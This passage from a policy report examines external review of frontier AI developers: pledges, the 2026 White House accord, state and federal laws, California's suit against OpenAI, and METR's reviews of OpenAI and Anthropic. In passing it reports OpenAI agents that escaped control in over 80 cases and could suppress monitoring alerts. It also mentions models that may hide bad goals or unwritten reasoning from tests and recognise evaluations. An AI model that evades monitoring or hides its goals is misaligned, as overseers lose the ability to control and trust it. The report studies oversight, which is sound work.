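Employees can make a misleading filing riskier for a company. *The State of AI*, a website, pointed out that if Anthropic understated the danger, readers could compare Hubinger's public warning with the company's account. US law also protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders. This rule doesn't protect an engineer who reports that a risk is too high if the company has described that risk honestly to investors.

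Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Those people have little power to enforce this because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the report needs no outside certification unless the company's own rules require it.

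Large investors may nevertheless have a financial reason to want safety across the industry. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash against all of them. A fund that owns shares in Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia would then lose money on all four, so it should care more than any single company does about whether the weakest developer has had an outside review. Index funds will often hold such a mix. But some of the biggest investors also profit from rapid development because they sell computing power or chips to AI companies. Amazon and Google, for example, each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares and supply much of its computing power.

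### A statement for everyone else

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, suggests that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus. The prospectus covers harm to outsiders only when it might cost Anthropic money. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of human skills at all. In the new statement, Anthropic would disclose who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

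This would give the public information that investors don't usually request. But a statement written by the company and checked by nobody outside it would have the same weakness as a system card. Chakravorti argues that the costs could eventually reach shareholders, which gives them some reason to support the idea. The argument is least convincing for harm spread among many people who will never sue.

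### Graded levels of assurance

Customers, insurers and investors could more easily reward good reviews if they could tell them apart from weak ones. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Higher levels require more access and a broader look at the company, and Level 4 involves continuous checks strong enough to withstand deliberate deception by the company. The institute recommended Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

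A bank could write "Level 2" into a contract without knowing much about AI evaluation, and an insurer could set its premium by level. In the two-company game, a low-effort imitation of review benefits a company only if too few people recognize it as an imitation. If someone other than the company assigned the level and it was published, people could tell when a four-day test had been described as an independent audit.

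An audit's level indicates how thorough it was, not whether the auditor found the company safe. A buyer who looks only at the level could choose a company that did badly in a thorough audit over one that did well in a more limited audit. Buyers would also need to ask for the findings and read them. Companies might also aim for the lowest level their customers accept and shop around for a lenient auditor, especially if they pay for the audit themselves.

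A more basic objection is that the science may not support such a scale yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Greater access can't fully solve this, because a model may behave differently in a situation nobody thought to test. The scale therefore describes what the auditors were able to examine more reliably than it measures the remaining risk.

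## Laws and official accords that call for outside review

Governments can pressure AI companies in ways that customers and investors can't. They can broker a joint pledge, threaten a law, offer legal protection to companies that admit reviewers, or require review and fine companies that refuse. So far they have mostly brokered pledges. Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

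In the two-company game, each company gained 1 by staying closed, whatever its rival did. A law removes that advantage if the expected penalty for staying closed is above 1. If regulators catch only one violation in five, the fine has to be above 5. Legal protection for companies that open up has the same effect if it is worth more than 1 to them, and it doesn't require regulators to catch anyone. A pledge has much less effect, because it changes a company's choice only if somebody punishes the company for breaking it. The effect of a threatened law depends on what companies think lawmakers will do, and the threat may lead companies to accept a mild review in the hope of avoiding a strict one.

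### The 2023 pledges to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. One promise concerned red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies said they would draw on independent experts for every major public release covered by the pledge.

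The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company could launch a slightly weaker model without involving outsiders. The September version instead applied to models more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) checked how well the 16 companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

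The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only eight got credit for external red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had red-teamed for all the risks the pledge listed. Microsoft and Amazon scored well overall but got no credit for external red-teaming.

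A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers counted only what companies had made public, and only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. A company that hired outside testers but didn't disclose it got no credit. The wording of the pledge also made scoring difficult. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their decisions, compared with 89.4% in the 2025 Transparency Index, which had much more precise questions.

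It is also unclear whether the pledge changed what companies did. The seven original signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 45%, although both groups were scored more than 15 months after signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the promises. If so, its higher scores reflect which companies signed early more than the effect of signing.

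The researchers blame the design of the pledge for much of the uncertainty, because the White House created no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. They recommend that future pledges specify what counts as keeping them and require companies to report their progress, for instance after six months.

### "If at all" at Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They came from more countries than the signatories of the 2023 pledge and included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu, now Z.ai, from China. xAI, which had not joined the 2023 pledge, also signed.

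The clauses on outsiders are weak. Companies assessing a model's risks should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models, their safety frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. A company could satisfy the second clause by saying that it involves no outsiders.

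It is hard to tell whether a company considered an external evaluation "as appropriate". The promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit was easier to check, because outsiders could see which companies missed the deadline. At least eight of the 16 companies appear on METR's list from February 2025, but some of the others were late.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document describes four layers of "controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

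1. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

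The accord's signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

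All of the six companies except xAI had already promised external red-teaming at the White House in 2023, and all five received credit for it in the study by Wang and colleagues. That promise was about testing models, and the accord goes further in one respect by calling for outsiders to check how each company controls its models. The Hugging Face attack was partly a failure of such controls.

But an auditor who asks only whether controls are "operating as intended" may approve a weak control that works as the company designed it. The accord also leaves most of the terms to the company. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a method of testing. It also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results, since the outside reviewers report to a committee of the company's board.

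The administration later added dates. It met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor in time, but not necessarily what the auditor can see. With four weeks to hire one, a company may take whoever is available.

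The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. Companies that wanted to avoid a stricter law therefore had a reason to make the voluntary steps look adequate.

### Why an open company might want a law

If the law requires every company to accept some minimum of outside review, an open company is at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals can no longer save money by avoiding review altogether. The open company can still do more than the law requires.

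Mandatory review would also make reviewers less dependent on a company's goodwill. Concern about that dependence influenced METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. If the law gives reviewers a right of access, they won't lose access by writing a harsh report. They may still soften their criticism if the company chooses and pays them, so the law also needs to address who hires them.

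Recent bills suggest that companies are more willing to accept rules that also bind their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois before they passed, according to Rebecca Kern, a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, uses the term "reverse federalism" for an approach in which similar state laws set a national standard before Congress acts. A less flattering explanation is that the companies helped shape the laws to make sure they could easily comply.

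Opponents of mandatory review worry that it will become box-ticking. An auditor can verify that a company has a written policy, holds the required meetings and runs the tests it promised, but this doesn't show that the tests would detect a dangerous model. Once the auditor signs off, the company can tell the public that it complies with the law, which may reassure people more than it should.

A legal minimum can also displace better reviews. Suppose a thorough review costs a company $10 million a year and the basic audit required by law costs $1 million. If customers and officials treat the two as equivalent, a company paying for the thorough review has a reason to switch to the basic one. The law could then weaken review at the companies that had been doing the most, even as it improves review at those that had been doing the least.

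This objection is a better reason to write the law carefully than to have no law. Even a basic audit could catch a company that ignored its own safety framework. A company is less likely to abandon a thorough review for a basic one if people can tell the two apart, and a law could help them do so by requiring every company to publish its auditor's terms and findings. A harder problem is that evaluators don't agree on how to show that a model is safe, so a law that prescribes particular tests could soon require the wrong ones.

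### Existing and proposed rules

The table compares the main rules in Europe and the United States as of December 2026. "Not checked" means the rule may contain a provision or its status may have changed. The entries for California's SB 813 and AB 1405 describe the bills as they stood in 2025.

| Rule | Who is covered | What outsiders must review | By whom | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
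| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | Each new model's most serious risks, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators, whom the company appoints | The underlying law has applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying law |
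| California SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Nothing, but the company must describe its use of outside assessors | Anyone the company chooses | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Models or applications for which a developer seeks certification | Private bodies that the state attorney general approves | Not law in 2025. Later status not checked | None for staying out. Certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits |
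| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Nothing, because the bill regulates auditors | Auditors that register with the state | Not law in 2025. Later status not checked | Not checked |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No annual audit | A state office oversees the companies' disclosures | January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers. Size limits not checked | Compliance with the required safeguards, every year | Independent auditors | Audits begin in 2028 | Not checked |
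| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with duties that vary by size | Independent verification, which one sponsor wants to expand | Organisations that a federal official licenses | Not law, and under revision | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

Only Illinois and the EU currently have rules that call for outsiders to examine a company's models or safeguards, and the EU's rule has large exceptions. It is part of the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires evaluations of the most capable models but doesn't say that outsiders must do them. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the rule on external evaluation.

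Under the Code, a company doesn't need external evaluators if its new model is about as safe as an existing one whose risks are well understood, or safer. That makes sense for a minor update, though the company makes the comparison itself. The company is also excused if it can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

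The Code's exception for companies that search for a suitable evaluator and find none could matter a great deal, because good evaluators are scarce. It prevents a shortage of reviewers from blocking new models. But a company that wants to avoid review could offer unattractive terms, receive no suitable applications and launch anyway. The Code would be harder to evade if companies had to publish the terms they offered.

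California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. Their reports on new models must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but as with the Seoul commitments, a developer can comply by reporting that there was no outside involvement. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required them, starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed.

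SB 813 would reward developers for getting certified by giving them a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would address companies' fear that safety evidence will help people sue them. But certifiers might compete for business by being lenient, and developers would then get the protection without a proper review. Injured people would also find it harder to win compensation, so the public would bear the losses from a lenient certifier's mistakes. AB 1405 could reduce this leniency by requiring auditors to register and follow rules on conduct and conflicts of interest, although it wouldn't require any developer to hire one.

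The fines vary widely. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. A large company could treat California's fine as a minor expense, although it would still have to consider embarrassment and the risk of further lawsuits.

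### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

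According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), all frontier developers would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time they deploy it, but could redact it to protect trade secrets or security. Large developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. An under secretary would license and supervise the organisations that carry out independent verification. Licensing would partly address the concern that outside review becomes box-ticking, because a company couldn't satisfy the law by hiring a friendly consultant with no relevant expertise. It would work only if the government can recognise good evaluators and is willing to remove bad ones.

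As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing new requirements that AI developers report incidents, disclose risks or undergo outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed replacing this ban with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one. She also wants to let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

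The bill's prospects were unclear in December. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

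Some Democrats want the government to do more of the testing itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and requiring high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release. Under government testing, companies would not choose their own reviewers, but the government would have to compete with them for the same scarce experts.

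Other attempts to override state AI laws have also failed to produce a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules can override conflicting state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

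Such pressure may weaken a law even if no court overturns it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have had little to do with the replacement, since Colorado had already delayed the law amid industry complaints. Still, a state considering mandatory audits would have seen that it might be sued.

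At a 1 December debate on federal preemption of state AI laws, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. His argument is stronger for AI law in general than for audits of frontier developers, because the frontier laws mostly cover a handful of very large companies, and one thorough audit could probably satisfy several states if they accepted each other's auditors. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without weakening those protections.

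### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also sue a company after something goes wrong and rely on the fear of a similar suit to influence other companies. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI signed agreements with its outside assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

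The suit relies on two older areas of law that are not specific to AI. One claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. The other is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning it endangered a considerable number of people. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

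OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the case when this coverage was published.

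OpenAI's reply suggests one way liability can encourage outside review. A company that has let independent experts examine its safeguards can use their work to argue that it behaved responsibly. If reviewers had checked the test environment before July and OpenAI had fixed what they found, the attack and any lawsuit over it might not have happened.

But the suit also gives companies a reason to say less. OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 cases. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report on how hard it is to supervise more capable models. A company that had never looked for such problems would have given him less evidence. Bonta does attack secrecy too, arguing that nobody knows the full extent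 of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

Whether the case encourages openness therefore depends on what a court punishes. If OpenAI loses because it misled the public about its safeguards, other companies will have a reason to make sure their claims are true, which an outside reviewer can help with. If it loses because of its own incident reports, other companies' lawyers will tell them to write fewer.

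The size of the penalty is also uncertain. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would be fined $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count far more violations than that. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but each misleading communication could count as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any fine, particularly if it gave an outside monitor access that the company couldn't withdraw.

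## What outside reviews of AI companies have changed

Outside reviews can give the public new information. They can also lead a company to correct a claim, to fix a fault in a model, safeguard or test, or to change a decision to train or release a model. The table sorts the best-documented cases by these four effects. Reviews have often informed the public and improved companies' tests and arguments, but there is no public sign that any of them stopped or delayed a model.

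| Review | What the public learned | Claims corrected | Faults fixed | Decision to train or release changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss (2025) | How OpenAI tested the model, and that it keeps its danger thresholds secret | None known | Several weaknesses in the tests | None known |
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports (October 2025 to May 2026) | Where METR disagreed with Anthropic | Several, mostly in drafts | None known | None known |
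| METR on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and its speed of progress (October and November 2026) | Progress had roughly doubled in speed | Anthropic moved closer to METR's view, for unclear reasons | Anthropic promised new security steps | None known |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack (2026) | How OpenAI's agents had worked together | None known | Hard to separate from OpenAI's own response | None known |
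| UK AI Security Institute on ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer (2025) | Little beyond OpenAI's summary | None known | Several weaknesses in the safeguards | None known |
| Uninvited audits of face-analysis software (2018 and 2019) | Error rates by sex and skin type | None known | Errors fell at all three companies in the first audit | None clearly due to the audits |

### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

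Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out what a malicious user could do with a model that anyone can download and train further. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that the copy did not reach the "High" danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. Few organisations outside the big developers could repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods instead, as it explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

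METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had required each recommendation to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

OpenAI acted on most of the urgent recommendations. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not beaten experts. METR recommended training the copy on material closer to this test, so OpenAI added biology protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. OpenAI also reran all the models on a newer version of ProtocolQA, because the old one had overstated their performance.

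OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI carried out only two of the six proposals for additional tests and did not adopt METR's one proposal for reducing risk, which was low priority.

The most important gap was in the sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. OpenAI first replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them. METR could help OpenAI test the model harder, but neither METR nor the public could tell what result would have counted as a failure.

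OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the review. It asked METR to remove a comparison between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version because it considers drafts confidential. METR had used the comparison to describe how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, so the removal left readers with less information on the point where OpenAI had been least forthcoming. METR says its conclusions did not change.

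OpenAI writes in a post that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. But its gpt-oss example is about changes to a test, and the company does not mention delaying or cancelling any release.

### Anthropic's drafts and METR's objections

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence that a company will correct its claims, though Anthropic made most of the corrections before publication. Anthropic described the first report, on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy.

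For that review, published in October 2025, METR read the full report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 had not crossed an internal danger threshold. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the safety argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

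An early version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new, so more than half of the original issues were gone. Anthropic had dealt with many of them by revising the report and others by explaining further to METR.

METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was about what reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple reasoning about a bad goal, or about being tested, may not need to be written down, so reading what the model writes would not reveal it. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the report's conclusion.

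METR considered the redactions to the report reasonable, but it asked Anthropic to summarise one important passage about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. In the published report, Anthropic said it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better training methods, but it did not include the figure.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, because the model could probably recognise some tests as artificial. METR also objected that Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey to show the limits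 of what the model could do on its own.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A company cannot have this evidence before it releases a model.

Anthropic privately told METR that its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR told readers that this made it slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

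In other cases METR dropped or downgraded an objection after Anthropic gave it more information. For example, METR was concerned that training might reward a model for seeking power. It became less concerned after Anthropic described its automated scan of the training environments, including that the scan had failed for 4% of them and that people had done a basic check of those. A good review should work this way, but readers then see a milder criticism without always seeing the evidence that led METR to soften it.

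METR's May 2026 review was much harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an employee survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small and employees struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field, also supported it.

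METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published two reviews, one of the original and one that took the expected changes into account. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but even in the updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

### Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2"

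In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it called a speedup above two "plausible", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

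The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation is a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

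In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike Anthropic, it thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. NDTV quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a comparison that an outsider with only the public version could not have made.

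### How METR estimated the speed of progress

METR published that review on 5 November, together with its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

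The main public evidence compares how fast Anthropic's scores on AI capability tests grew before and after October 2025. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, its Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR divided the later growth rate of Anthropic's scores by the earlier one and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

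The result depends heavily on the choice of data and method. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. At a ratio of 1.9, Anthropic made as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in about 23 at its earlier pace. The equivalent is about 17 months at a ratio of 1.4 and 13 at 1.1. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower ratio when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

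METR also considered evidence that readers could not fully see. It used data on computing power to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It also interviewed about 15 employees and looked at informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

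The index has other weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to grade, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team.

### A hundred pages, mostly without the best evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say it had found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would hold back progress within 12 months, but it could not publish the details. It also had to leave out key intermediate measures and estimates of how much training methods had improved.

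Readers can partly judge the comparison of growth rates, because METR could discuss the scores of unreleased models under code names, but they cannot check the 80% estimate or the claim about bottlenecks. Being unable to check the claim about bottlenecks is a serious problem, because METR's own view of them changed several times as it received more detail, and readers have none of that detail.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). As a compromise, Anthropic could show the full report to public officials. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

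A much lighter review had come out two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. When reviewers see more secrets, a company will want to remove more from their review, so deeper access can produce a more important conclusion that the public is less able to check.

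The November assessment had limits besides redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A member of METR's team also discussed a role at Anthropic and received an offer. The person declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Both matters are public because METR disclosed them.

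### What followed the November finding

The assessment changed what some well-informed people believed. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. thezvi was less surprised, partly because a system card six weeks earlier had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. For readers like him, the assessment mainly added an outsider's judgement and data on unreleased models.

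Anthropic also changed its public position. In the week METR published, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is closer to METR's view than the August wording. METR may have influenced this change, but Anthropic had also trained more capable models since July and might have changed its wording anyway. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

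McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the acceleration, including where the company stood against its policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. He did not announce any change in what Anthropic would train or release. Whether the review led to a fix depends on what the new steps are and whether Anthropic had already planned them.

### After an attack and before a launch

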